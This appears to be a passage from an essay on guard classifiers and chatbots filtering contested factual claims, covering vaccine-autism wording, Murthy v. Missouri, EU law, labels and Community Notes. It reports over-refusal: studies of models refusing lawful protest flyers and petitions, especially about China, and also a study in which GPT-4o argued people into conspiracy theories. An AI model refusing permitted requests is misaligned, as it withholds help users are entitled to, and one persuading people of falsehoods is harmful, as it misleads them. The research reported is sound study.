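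Here is how a filter would treat the two opposing claims if it followed its deference rule literally:

| The filter blocks whatever contradicts | "Vaccines cause autism" | "Vaccines do not cause autism" |
|---|---|---|
| the CDC, before the change | Block | Allow |
| the CDC, after the change | Unclear | Block |
| the WHO | Block | Allow |
| either the CDC or the WHO, after the change | Block | Block |

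The rule that had protected the specialists' view would have started to suppress it overnight. The rule in the last row, which resembles YouTube's, would prevent a chatbot from giving any definite answer. A filter could also easily misread the page. Newser's *CDC Adds Asterisk to Page on Autism, Vaccines* (2025) reports that the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed, with an asterisk, after Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had assured a senator that the CDC would not remove such statements. A filter that searched the web and read only the heading would have reached the opposite verdict from one that read the text.

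Official wording such as "not ruled out" can also mislead a filter. The phrase fairly describes a laboratory leak, to which many experts give a substantial probability. But no study can completely rule out a very small effect, so by the same standard nobody could call any food or medicine harmless. A classifier that matched a claim to the CDC's sentence would treat the effect in that sentence and a laboratory leak as equally open possibilities.

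### When officials and specialists disagree

One option is to follow the specialists. Goldman's kinds of evidence favour them in the autism case. Separate teams in several countries have studied the question, so their agreement counts for much more than agreement among people who repeat someone else's view. The CDC's new wording, by contrast, came from a department whose head had long campaigned against vaccines. *CDC Site Now Denies Scientific Conclusion That Vaccines Don’t Cause Autism* (Stobbe, 2025) describes the change as part of a wider effort by the department to revisit accepted findings on vaccine safety.

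An operator that defers to specialists has to decide which ones to trust, a decision that deferring to an official body was supposed to avoid. In harder cases, it may also choose badly. In March 2020, many infection-control specialists agreed with the WHO that COVID-19 was not airborne, and much of the opposition came from physicists and engineers who study air.

A more cautious rule is to block neither claim when an official body and most specialists disagree. The chatbot can still answer that vaccines do not cause autism, because the official body's dissent doesn't make the science contested. But the dissent removes the operator's main excuse for blocking, that it had left the decision to someone else. Blocking either claim would also block accurate statements about the dispute. A parent who asks what the CDC now says about autism should get a correct answer, which has to repeat the CDC's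 claim.

### How the American lawsuit ended

Companies defer by choice, but officials can also press them to remove content. In 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the Biden administration, alleging that officials had coerced platforms into removing posts about COVID-19, the 2020 election and a news story about Hunter Biden's laptop. A district judge ordered officials to stop, and an appeals court upheld a narrower version of the order.

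In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's ruling in *Murthy v. Missouri* by six votes to three. DiResta (2026) explains in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* that the majority found the plaintiffs lacked standing. Most of them could not trace the removal of their posts to anything the government had said, and the platforms had their own reasons to moderate. The justices did not decide whether officials had broken the law.

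The case ended when the judge approved a settlement on March 25, 2026, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). By then the Trump administration was the defendant and largely agreed with the plaintiffs. Jayanta Bhattacharya, one of the original plaintiffs, had withdrawn because he had become director of the National Institutes of Health, one of the agencies he was suing.

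The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency from threatening to punish Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube to get the plaintiffs' protected posts taken down. The ban lasts ten years and doesn't cover anyone else's posts. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is wrong. Neither the settlement, in which the government admitted nothing, nor the Supreme Court's ruling is good evidence of whether the alleged censorship took place.

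The decree does not cover companies as developers of chatbots or guard classifiers. The First Amendment still prohibits officials from coercing them, but a developer that changes a category list after an official calls leaves much less evidence than a platform that deletes a post.

Governments can also intervene in the name of accuracy. In July 2026 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, was taking comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their models' answers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not be the arbiter of truth. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, adds that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. Stopping companies from secretly slanting answers is a reasonable aim, but to punish a distorted answer about vaccines and autism,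 the FTC would first have to choose between the CDC's page and the specialists.

### Flyers about kings and presidents

A chatbot may reflect a government's restrictions even when no official has asked for this. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers sent requests about ten countries and territories to ten models from six companies. Five of the places, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, actively punish criticism of their rulers, while the other five, including Chile, Britain and the United States, don't. The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address and repeated each request five times.

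The models refused 34% of requests for a protest flyer or satirical limerick about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping. One refusal extended to "any other political leader", but the model wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

The Oversight Board doesn't claim to know the cause. Local speech laws can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan has strong protections for speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Some models' responses mentioned the danger to protesters, which is a real concern in Thailand but much less of one in Britain. When the researchers asked for opinions about leaders, rather than for flyers and limericks, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups.

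Training data may explain part of the pattern. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study in *Nature*. When asked in English, ChatGPT said that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it said that the answer depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

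Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a better-controlled test. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Here is how often four Chinese and four American models refused the English versions:

| Developers | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
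| Chinese | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| American | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

Since the requests were otherwise identical, general caution can't explain the difference between the first two columns. In one case the Chinese model Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in China.

The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of a government, compared with 42% of requests only to criticise one. This fits earlier research, which found that censors in China worry more about collective action than about complaints. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't establish that Chinese regulation caused the refusals. Counting refusals may also understate the problem. When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, 23% of the political answers deflected the request without openly refusing it, compared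 with 2% in English.

A flyer is mostly criticism rather than factual claims, so neither study tested whether models misjudge facts in a government's favor. The studies matter here because developers build filters from such models. The Oversight Board's researchers had switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters, so the refusals came from the models themselves. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests for critical material about the permissive places and 30% of those about the restrictive ones. Meta built Llama Guard 4 from a related model, Llama 4 Scout. It is unclear whether the filter shows the same disparity, and an operator who installs it would have no easy way to find out.

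### One filter in many products

A popular guard classifier can filter messages for a bank's help desk, a homework app and a medical chatbot at once. If it wrongly rejects a true claim, the mistake affects all three, whereas a newspaper editor who wrongly rejects a true story affects one newspaper.

Suppose a million people, divided equally among ten chatbots, all ask about the same set of true claims. Each chatbot has its own filter, which wrongly blocks any given claim with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. On average, 100,000 people will miss a given claim, but the chance that all ten chatbots block it is one in ten billion. If all ten chatbots use the same filter, the average is still 100,000, but about one claim in ten will be blocked for all million people.

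The second arrangement, a shared filter, is much worse for a contested claim. People discover that an accepted view is wrong when somebody hears the objection and follows it up, and 900,000 people who have heard it can do that for the rest. A user who checks one chatbot against another may also take the matching answers as confirmation, even though both chatbots use the same filter.

A shared filter has advantages. Its developer can afford better testing than ten small companies could, outsiders have only one system to audit, and one correction fixes every product that installs the update. For settled and dangerous falsehoods, such as the claim that drinking bleach is safe, these advantages probably outweigh the risk, since there is little to gain from ten filters judging them differently. Real filters also fall between the two extremes, because operators set their own thresholds and can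 sometimes rewrite the categories.

Scale also weakens the comparison with a newspaper that declines a letter. The letter's author can try another paper. An operator that withholds an answer may be exercising only its own editorial judgement, but the user has fewer alternatives when many chatbots rely on the same few models and filters.

### Does declining to judge favour one side?

Defenders of blocking can reply that an operator who stays out of a dispute also takes a side. The CDC, for example, now says only that nobody has ruled out vaccines as a cause of autism, but that creates enough doubt for somebody who wants parents to hesitate. A chatbot that treated the two positions as equally respectable would help that side, whatever its operator intended.

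This is a strong objection to false balance but a weaker argument for blocking, because an operator can judge a claim without hiding it. The chatbot can state plainly that vaccines do not cause autism and explain how researchers know. That is ordinary expert testimony, and the user can accept it, question it or look elsewhere.

An operator that is wrong about a disputed fact may also stay wrong for longer if it blocks the opposing view than if its chatbot only asserts its own. Users who come across the opposing view can point out the mistake, and blocking means fewer people will see that view.

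## Whether a wrongful block can be undone

The importance of an operator's uncorrected mistake depends partly on what the operator can repair after discovering it. Premise 5 of the argument for blocking is that wrongful blocks do less harm than blocking prevents, and that the operator can put them right. Software can restore a post in a second, but the post may no longer be of much use to anybody by then.

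### What a correction can restore

A mistake is reversible if correcting it later leaves people about as well off as if nobody had made it. In June 2021 YouTube told Right Wing Watch, a group that monitors right-wing conspiracy theories, that it had permanently suspended the group's channel. The Daily Beast's *YouTube Bans and Then Unbans Right Wing Watch* (2021) reports that YouTube called this a mistake and reinstated the channel within hours. Few wrongful blocks are easier to reverse. If a platform removes a correct post about polling hours the day before an election, restoring it the day after doesn't help the voters who needed it.

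When a chatbot's filter wrongly blocks an answer, there may be nothing to restore. A user asks whether she can combine two medicines, and the filter replaces the answer with a stock apology. She can't easily appeal, because she doesn't know what the answer was. The operator can fix the classifier for later users, but by then she has taken the medicines or gone without. Often the loss is much smaller, because she can rephrase the question or call a pharmacist.

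Some of the harm from letting false claims through can also be undone. People who read that the virus was man-made can read a correction later, although many never will. But someone who follows advice to switch on a fan during a gas leak may die before anyone can correct it.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed a decision in which only one of the mistakes is permanent. A government that leaves a wild valley alone can still dam it later, but it can't get the valley back once it has built the dam.

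In an example with invented numbers, a dam is worth 5 per decade, and the wild valley is equally likely to be worth 8 per decade or nothing, which averages 4. Biologists will know which by the end of the first decade. If the government ignores the biologists, it should build now, because two decades of dam are worth 10, while two decades of valley average only 8 and one decade of each averages 9.

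If the government waits for the biologists, it gets an average of 4 in the first decade. In the second decade, it keeps the valley if the valley is worth 8, and builds the dam, worth 5, if the valley is worth nothing. That averages 6.5, for a total of 10.5, so waiting is now the better choice. The chance to learn adds 1.5 to the value of waiting, which was 9 without it.

Economists call this extra amount quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the decision-maker is uncertain, can't undo the commitment, and has a chance to learn more.

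It's obvious which choice keeps the government's options open, but much less obvious which one does so for a filter. Critics of blocking can apply the same argument to filters and say that a platform should leave a contested claim up for now, because it can always remove the claim if it turns out to be false. But the platform can also release a claim it has blocked, and either choice may do permanent damage before it is reversed. The OECD makes a similar point about environmental policy, where both the benefits and the costs of acting may be irreversible.

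### Blocking now, learning later

The rule for a single claim was to block it when the probability that it is false exceeds *L* / (*L* + *H*). Now suppose the truth comes out after a year and the operator then corrects any mistake.

During that year, a wrongful block causes a loss of 1 (*L*) and a wrongful pass causes a loss of 9 (*H*). Both numbers are invented. If the correction stops all further losses, the operator should block when the chance that the claim is false exceeds 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

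But the effects of a wrongful block may outlast it. The author's audience may have gone elsewhere, and some patients may have chosen a treatment without hearing about its side effects. If these lasting losses come to 3, *L* rises to 4 and the threshold to 4 / (4 + 9), or about 31%. An operator should then allow a claim it thinks has a 20% chance of being false, which it should have blocked under the earlier threshold.

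Defenders of blocking can likewise increase *H*, because some people who believed the false claim may have permanent injuries. If these injuries add 27, *H* becomes 36 and the threshold drops back to 10%.

| Which mistakes leave lasting damage | *L* | *H* | Block if the chance of falsehood is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Wrongful blocks | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| Both | 4 | 36 | 10% |
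| Wrongful passes | 1 | 36 | 3% |

Whether irreversibility is a reason for or against blocking depends on which does more lasting damage, wrongly blocking a claim or letting a false one through. For advice about gas leaks, nearly all the lasting damage comes from letting false advice through. For the origin of the virus, most of it probably comes from blocking, because a ban can keep people out of the debate while governments are deciding whether to investigate. Claims about a drug's side effects are the hardest to judge, since a patient can suffer permanent harm from believing a false warning or from never seeing a true one.

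### When a block hides the mistake

The example assumes that the truth becomes known after a year whatever the operator does. Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption about the valley. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this kind of learning "independent learning" because the information arrives with time, regardless of the decision about development.

This is less plausible for a filter because, much as Mill warned, an operator that blocks an objection may also block the discussion that would have shown that the block was a mistake.

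The effect on the threshold can be large. If a wrongful block does 1 unit of harm per year and no lasting damage, but the truth has only a one-in-four chance of coming out in each year of the block, the block will last four years on average. *L* is then 4, and the threshold is again about 31%.

Operators also tend to hear more about dangerous advice that the filter missed than about good advice that it blocked. A user injured by a chatbot's advice may sue or call a reporter, while a user who was refused good advice may complain about the refusal but can't report that the missing answer was correct. An operator that adjusts its filter in response to reported injuries will therefore tend to block too much. The problem gets worse if the developer treats everything the filter blocked as a violation when training the next version.

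Allowing every claim doesn't guarantee that people will learn the truth either, since thousands of false posts can bury a good study.

### Did blocking delay any corrections?

The pandemic provides only weak evidence that blocking posts delayed corrections. The pressure on the WHO over airborne spread, and on Facebook over its ban on claims that the virus was man-made, came largely from outside social media, so blocking posts clearly didn't stop people from learning. It may have slowed them down, but nobody can tell from these two cases how soon the corrections would have come if platforms had blocked nothing.

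This is less reassuring if scientists and journalists use chatbots to look for objections. A filter could then affect the research as well as the public discussion of it.

A related question is whether companies find their own mistakes when users can't appeal. In the second quarter of 2020, Instagram received no appeals and Facebook very few, because the company that runs both had cut back its appeals process during the pandemic. The digital rights group EFF compared removals of alleged terrorist content before and after the change. The percentages are calculated from its figures.

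| | Posts removed | Posts restored | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, January–March | 440,000 | 690 | 0.16% |
| Instagram, April–June | about 380,000 | 70 | 0.02% |
| Facebook, January–March | 6.3 million | 199,200 | 3.2% |
| Facebook, April–June | 8.7 million | 533,000 | 6.1% |

Restorations on Instagram fell by about 90%. Appeals had led to 500 of the 690 restorations in the first quarter, so losing them explains most of the drop. But restorations without an appeal also fell, from 190 to 70, which suggests that the company was doing less checking of its own.

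Facebook's numbers are evidence for the opposite view. It restored a larger share of posts in the second quarter, without waiting for users to appeal. A company can evidently find many of its own mistakes if it looks for them. But recognising that a video documents a war crime is easier than discovering that a disputed claim is true, so these figures may be weak evidence about filters for false claims.

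### Notice, reasons, appeals, logs and expiry dates

Operators can make wrongful blocks shorter and less damaging. In the earlier example, a user asks whether she can register to vote on election day, and the filter withholds the chatbot's correct answer.

The operator should first tell the user that a filter withheld an answer. A vague apology might lead the user to think the chatbot had no answer. The user also needs to know which statement the filter flagged as false and which rule it applied, not just a code such as "S13".

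A user whose statement about voting rules is blocked should be able to appeal to a person who can look up the current rules and answer before the election. Few users would appeal, judging by YouTube, where uploaders appealed only about 3% of removals in 2020.

Logs can help people who don't appeal. The operator would record each withheld answer with its score, the date, and the versions of the classifier and the rule. If one user wins an appeal because the rule was out of date, the operator can find every other answer that the same rule blocked and notify the people who asked. It can also check a random sample of blocks to estimate how many were mistakes. But the log would reduce privacy because it would contain questions about people's illnesses and politics. The operator should therefore limit who can read it and delete old entries.

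An expiry date makes a rule lapse unless somebody renews it. With a 90-day limit, Facebook would have had to reconsider its ban on "man-made" claims on May 9, 2021, only 17 days before it dropped the ban anyway. A filter that followed the WHO on airborne spread would have come up for review about seven times before the WHO used the word "airborne". Reviewers who checked only whether the WHO had changed its position would have renewed the rule each time, so they would have needed to look at the evidence too.

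An operator that did all of this could make a fair case for premise 5 when a wrongful block causes small, short-lived losses. But none of it would help a patient who had already acted without the withheld warning.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, makes some of these remedies compulsory. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If such a service removes or demotes a user's post, or suspends her account, because it considers her content illegal or against its terms, it must give her a "clear and specific statement of reasons". In that statement, the service must give the facts and the rule behind its decision, disclose whether software was involved, and explain how she can contest it.

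Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. The platform must promptly reverse the decision if the complaint shows that it was wrong. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, so a platform can't leave this entirely to software. Under Article 21, users can also go to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide but can't bind the platform.

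Whether any of this applies to chatbots depends on how the law classifies them. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users share content publicly. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the new duties start in January 2027 and apply to ChatGPT's search function. It is still unclear how they affect ordinary chat.

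The law defines search engines separately from hosting services and platforms, so the designation doesn't by itself bring ChatGPT under Article 17 or 20. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's search function is a hosting service, because it stores users' feedback to personalise results. Even if a court agreed, both articles cover only restrictions on information that the user provided, which includes her question but not the chatbot's answer.

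| What happens | Reasons under Article 17? | Complaint under Article 20? |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit removes a user's post | Yes | Yes |
| A filter blocks a user's question to a chatbot | Perhaps, if the chatbot is a hosting service | Probably not, because the chat is private |
| A filter withholds the chatbot's answer | Probably not | Probably not |

A user who copies a chatbot's answer to Reddit is entitled to reasons and a complaint procedure if Reddit removes it, but she is probably entitled to neither if the chatbot's own filter withholds the same answer from her.

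Other parts of the law may help indirectly. Article 15 requires yearly reports, including for search engines, that give the possible error rate of automated moderation. But the law defines moderation as dealing with content from users, so companies could argue that a filter on the chatbot's own answers doesn't count. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect more from the duty to assess systemic risks and from the right of approved researchers to request data. Researchers might use that right to find out how often a filter withholds true answers, but an individual user couldn't use it to challenge a block.

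### YouTube's offer to banned creators

YouTube has tried to undo many old bans. In 2023 it retired its rule against false claims of fraud in past US presidential elections, and in 2024 it retired its COVID-19 rules, but many creators it had banned under them stayed banned. On September 23, 2025, lawyers for its parent company, Alphabet, told a congressional committee that YouTube would allow "all creators" to rejoin if it had terminated them for repeatedly breaking those rules, according to CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*.

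But in a post on X quoted by The Advocate, YouTube called the plan a "limited pilot project" that would also include some creators banned for other reasons. When the pilot started in October, YouTube said successful applicants would get a new channel and have to rebuild their audience. They could upload their old videos again if the videos met the current rules. According to YouTube's help page, the rollout is gradual and isn't immediately open to everyone who is eligible.

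The Washington Examiner's *Conservative content creators doubt YouTube’s free speech turnaround* describes uneven results. The streamer Sneako got his original channel back after a three-year ban over COVID-19 rules. Tim Gionet, whose ban YouTube attributed to hate speech, had to start again, and said he had lost his only recording of a meeting with the late activist Charlie Kirk. YouTube shut down new channels that the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones and the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes opened outside the application process.

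Joseph Mercola's case gives some idea of how many subscribers a ban can take away. YouTube terminated his medical channel in 2021 over claims about COVID-19 vaccines, when it had more than 300,000 subscribers. In 2025, a year and a half after he had started posting again, his active channel had about 27,800. His ban may well have been justified, and judges found it reasonable for YouTube to consider his content harmful. But a doctor banned for a true claim could have lost just as many subscribers.

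YouTube's appeals process might not have helped that doctor. The company judges appeals by the rules in force when the creator appeals, so creators can benefit when it withdraws a bad rule, but they must appeal within a year of termination. If the same limit applied in 2021, anyone banned that year lost the right to appeal well before YouTube retired its COVID-19 rules. An appeal window should stay open until some time after the rule it concerns is withdrawn.

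The offer is also poor evidence about which bans were mistakes. Alphabet wrote in its letter that Biden administration officials had pressed it to remove videos that broke none of its rules. Raskin (2025), the senior Democrat on the committee, replied that the letter "reads like a coerced confession" and that none of the 20 Alphabet employees the committee had interviewed had testified to coercion. He also pointed out that, within days of the letter, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit by Donald Trump over his suspended account.

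YouTube made the offer on the grounds that it had retired the rules, and it didn't announce any review of whether the banned claims were true. A creator who had correctly warned that COVID-19 was airborne would have to use the same process as one who had claimed that vaccines make people magnetic.

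## Alternatives to blocking

If a disputed claim turns out to be true, an operator that showed it with a warning has much less to correct than one that blocked it. Premise 6 of the argument for blocking is that no gentler measure works as well. The main alternatives are warning labels, a middle category for doubtful content, answers that set out the evidence, and blocking only a few kinds of claim. They differ in how much harm they prevent, how much harm their mistakes cause, and how much authority the operator has to claim.

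### What a label does to belief

In *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed research on labels shown with posts and concluded that they reduce both belief in false posts and sharing of them. The size of the reduction depends on the label's design and on the content. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 participants and found that labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. People who distrusted fact-checkers responded less, but MIT Sloan reports an effect even among the quarter of participants who trusted fact-checkers least.

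Readers still mostly believe a claim after it is labeled, so a label is far too weak a response to advice to switch on a fan during a gas leak. For a contested claim, that weakness looks like an advantage, because a mistaken label should do less damage than a mistaken block.

Labeling disputed content can do less harm than blocking it and still be worse than leaving it alone. Suppose a filter raises 100 alarms and half are right. Using invented numbers, say each correct block prevents 1 unit of harm and each wrongful block causes 2. Blocking then prevents 50 units of harm and causes 100, a net loss of 50. If a label has a quarter of the effect of a block in both directions, labeling prevents 12.5 units and causes 25, a net loss of 12.5. Leaving the content alone would avoid that loss.

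Labels are better than doing nothing here only if a wrongful label does proportionally less harm than a correct one does good. If a wrongful label does only a tenth as much harm as a wrongful block, the harm drops to 10 and the labels do slightly more good than harm. This seems plausible, since readers can follow a link to the evidence and tell the operator about a mistake. But the combined experiments can't confirm it, because the labels in them were on false posts.

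Who issues the warning may also matter. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes mixed evidence, including a 2020 study by Yaqub and colleagues in which labels from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than labels from news media, the public or an AI. An automated filter's label is an AI label, unless the operator attributes it to a fact-checker.

### The posts without labels

Labels can also change how people read content without labels. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) worry that readers will assume an unlabelled headline has been checked and approved.

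This can be a perfectly rational inference. Suppose a reader thinks a headline is as likely to be true as false, and believes that fact-checkers examine 75% of headlines, never err, and label the false ones. Every true headline will lack a label, but only 25% of false ones will. When the reader sees no label, the probability that the headline is true is

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 80%

If fact-checkers examine only 5% of headlines, the same calculation gives about 51%, so the missing label means almost nothing.

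In 2017, Pennycook's team tested Facebook's label at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on 5,271 Americans. They put it on half of the false headlines. The label had two tiny effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, perceived accuracy fell from 0.220 to 0.187 for false headlines with the label and rose to 0.229 for those without it.

The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Here the effects were much larger:

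| Headline | No labels anywhere | "FALSE" stamps only |
|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The stamps were on three quarters of the false headlines, so the average sharing rate for all false headlines dropped from 29.8% to about 21%, a clear net benefit. If fewer than about a third had been stamped and the effects had stayed the same size, the extra sharing of unstamped ones would have cancelled that benefit. But the effects would probably have changed. The researchers had told participants that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, which gave them reason to take a missing stamp as a sign that a headline was true.

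In a third group, headlines that had been verified as true got a "TRUE" stamp, and the implied truth effect disappeared. This remedy is awkward for a filter because the operator would have to verify true answers as well as catch false ones. The effect is also not a reason to prefer blocking, because a user who knows that a chatbot's filter removes false claims has the same reason to trust whatever gets through.

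All the false headlines in the first experiment were fabrications that Snopes had found entirely untrue. We know much less about how readers respond to a label on a claim that experts dispute.

### Notes written by users

Somebody has to decide which posts get a label, and X leaves this to its users. Under Community Notes, which Twitter began testing in 2021, volunteers write notes on posts and other volunteers rate them as helpful or not. X has published the algorithm that decides which notes everyone can see. In simplified form, it models each rating as

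rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates the last four quantities from the pattern of ratings, and a note generally appears if its helpfulness is at least 0.4.

Suppose the average rating is 0.4, and two equally generous camps have viewpoints of −1 and +1. A note that both camps rate 0.9 has a helpfulness of 0.5, so it appears. If one camp rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, the mean rating is 0.5, so the note's helpfulness is only 0.1 and it stays hidden. The algorithm attributes the difference between the camps' ratings to viewpoint.

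X needs little authority for this, because it doesn't rule on the facts. The system will show no note on most politically contested claims, which is often the right response. But because it relies on agreement between camps rather than expertise, a correct note about vaccines and autism may never appear if one camp rejects it, even though specialists regard the matter as settled.

Published notes seem to be accurate. A 2024 study in *JAMA* found about 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes never became public. Those that did took about two weeks on average that year, down from more than 100 days in 2022. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Slaughter and colleagues estimated that reposts fell by about 46% once a note appeared, but by only about 12% over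 a post's whole life, because much of the sharing had already happened.

In July 2025, X began letting AI programs write notes as well. Human raters still decide which notes appear, so the change speeds up writing more than it shortens the wait for raters to agree. In a 2025 paper, researchers from X and several universities acknowledge that AI writers may produce notes that are persuasive but wrong if raters reward polish as well as accuracy.

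In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes from users, starting with X's open-source algorithm. It stopped using the American fact-checkers that April. Meta also said that notes would not reduce a post's distribution, whereas fact-checkers' ratings often had, so a label like the one on the BMJ article could no longer cut an article's reach. But Facebook lost people whose job was to respond to a new hoax the same day. Many users now ask a chatbot instead, as The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) describes, and some got more falsehoods in reply during that year's fighting between India and Pakistan.

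### A label made from two models' disagreement

A guard classifier could avoid some bad verdicts with a third option besides "safe" and "unsafe". Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label sounds like one. Human annotators and models had both produced few examples of it, so the developers manufactured them.

They had noticed that the mix of training examples changes how tolerant a classifier is. When they doubled the share of safe examples, the classifier began to pass borderline texts that it had previously called unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, they then built the label in four steps:

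1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On each half they trained a strict model and a loose model, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
3. The models trained on one half labelled the other half.
4. Where the strict and loose predictions conflicted, the text became "controversial".

(The report says the strict model was the one trained on extra safe examples. This contradicts the team's earlier finding, so the two descriptions are probably swapped.) The team then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help clean up the labels.

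The two models started from the same base model and learned from the same pool of data, so their disagreement only indicates that a text lies near the boundary between safe and unsafe. A question about picking locks could easily fall near that boundary without involving any disputed fact. Both models could also confidently call "the virus leaked from a laboratory" unsafe because their shared training data describes it as a conspiracy theory. The claim would then not count as controversial, even though virologists disagree about it.

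*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes a "Needs Caution" category, which NVIDIA created so that a classifier would not have to block ambiguous requests as unsafe. At least three human annotators looked at each conversation, and they agreed about 74% of the time. The category covers 3,461 of roughly 26,000 examples. It records the annotators' doubt about whether a conversation was safe, but nobody had asked them to judge what specialists think of a claim.

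Both systems convert their uncertain label to safe or unsafe before a result reaches the user. The operator of Qwen3Guard picks a strict mode, which treats "controversial" as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe. NVIDIA trained a "defensive" classifier that counts "Needs Caution" as unsafe and a "permissive" one that counts it as safe. Which setting works better depends on the test. With the largest Qwen3Guard model, strict mode had an F1 of 91.4 on prompts from NVIDIA's first Aegis dataset, against 76.0 for loose mode. On a set of real chatbot conversations, loose mode scored 82.8 and strict mode 68.9. The published average uses whichever mode did better on each test, but an operator has to choose a mode without knowing which will do better.

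Switching modes changes how many doubtful claims the filter blocks. In the benchmark of 14 guard models, counting the middle label as unsafe produced many false positives. A middle category would be more useful if it triggered something other than blocking or allowing, such as sending the question back to the chatbot with an instruction to look for evidence on both sides. The developer would then have to define the category by the state of the evidence and have people who know the subject label the examples.

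### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Unlike a label or a filter, a chatbot can answer a person's particular reasons for believing a claim.

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested whether an AI model could persuade people to doubt conspiracy theories they believed. The 2,190 American participants each described a theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds with some participants and discussed an unrelated topic with a control group. The arguments reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model made and found 127 true and one misleading.

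A short conversation with an AI model reduced belief by nearly as much as a label does, among people who had already made up their minds, and without hiding anything. In a 2025 follow-up, the researchers varied the model's instructions and found that the effect largely vanished when the model had to persuade without facts and evidence.

In a January 2026 follow-up, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them, and told it to argue either for or against the theory. A version without safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did about as well. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the theories. That instruction protects people much less when a claim is contested, because a model could persuade them of either side by selecting accurate facts. An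 operator that wants to inform people about such a claim should therefore not tell the model to persuade them.

Another experiment from 2024 gives a reason to be careful with stated uncertainty. Matthew DeVerna and three co-authors showed people 40 political headlines, half of them true, together with ChatGPT's judgement of each. The model rejected 90% of the false headlines, but was unsure about most of the true ones and called some of them false. On average, its judgements did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure.

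The model in that study dates from early 2023 and could not search the web, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current chatbots. But readers may well still react to "unsure" in the same way. They seem to have taken it as mild support for the headline, perhaps because they expected the chatbot to clearly reject a false one. An uncertain chatbot should therefore give the reason, for instance that nobody has confirmed the story or that two good studies conflict.

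### The chatbot tests of 2025 and 2026

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots with false claims. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had begun searching the web. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the chatbots' rate of spreading false claims doubled over the same year.

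If the remaining answers all corrected the claim, corrections also rose, from about half of all answers to 65%. Somewhat more than half of the questions that chatbots had previously declined would then have led to a falsehood, and the rest to a correction. This is only a rough guide, because the questions and the models also changed during the year. Given these numbers, a defender of blocking could reasonably prefer the refusals.

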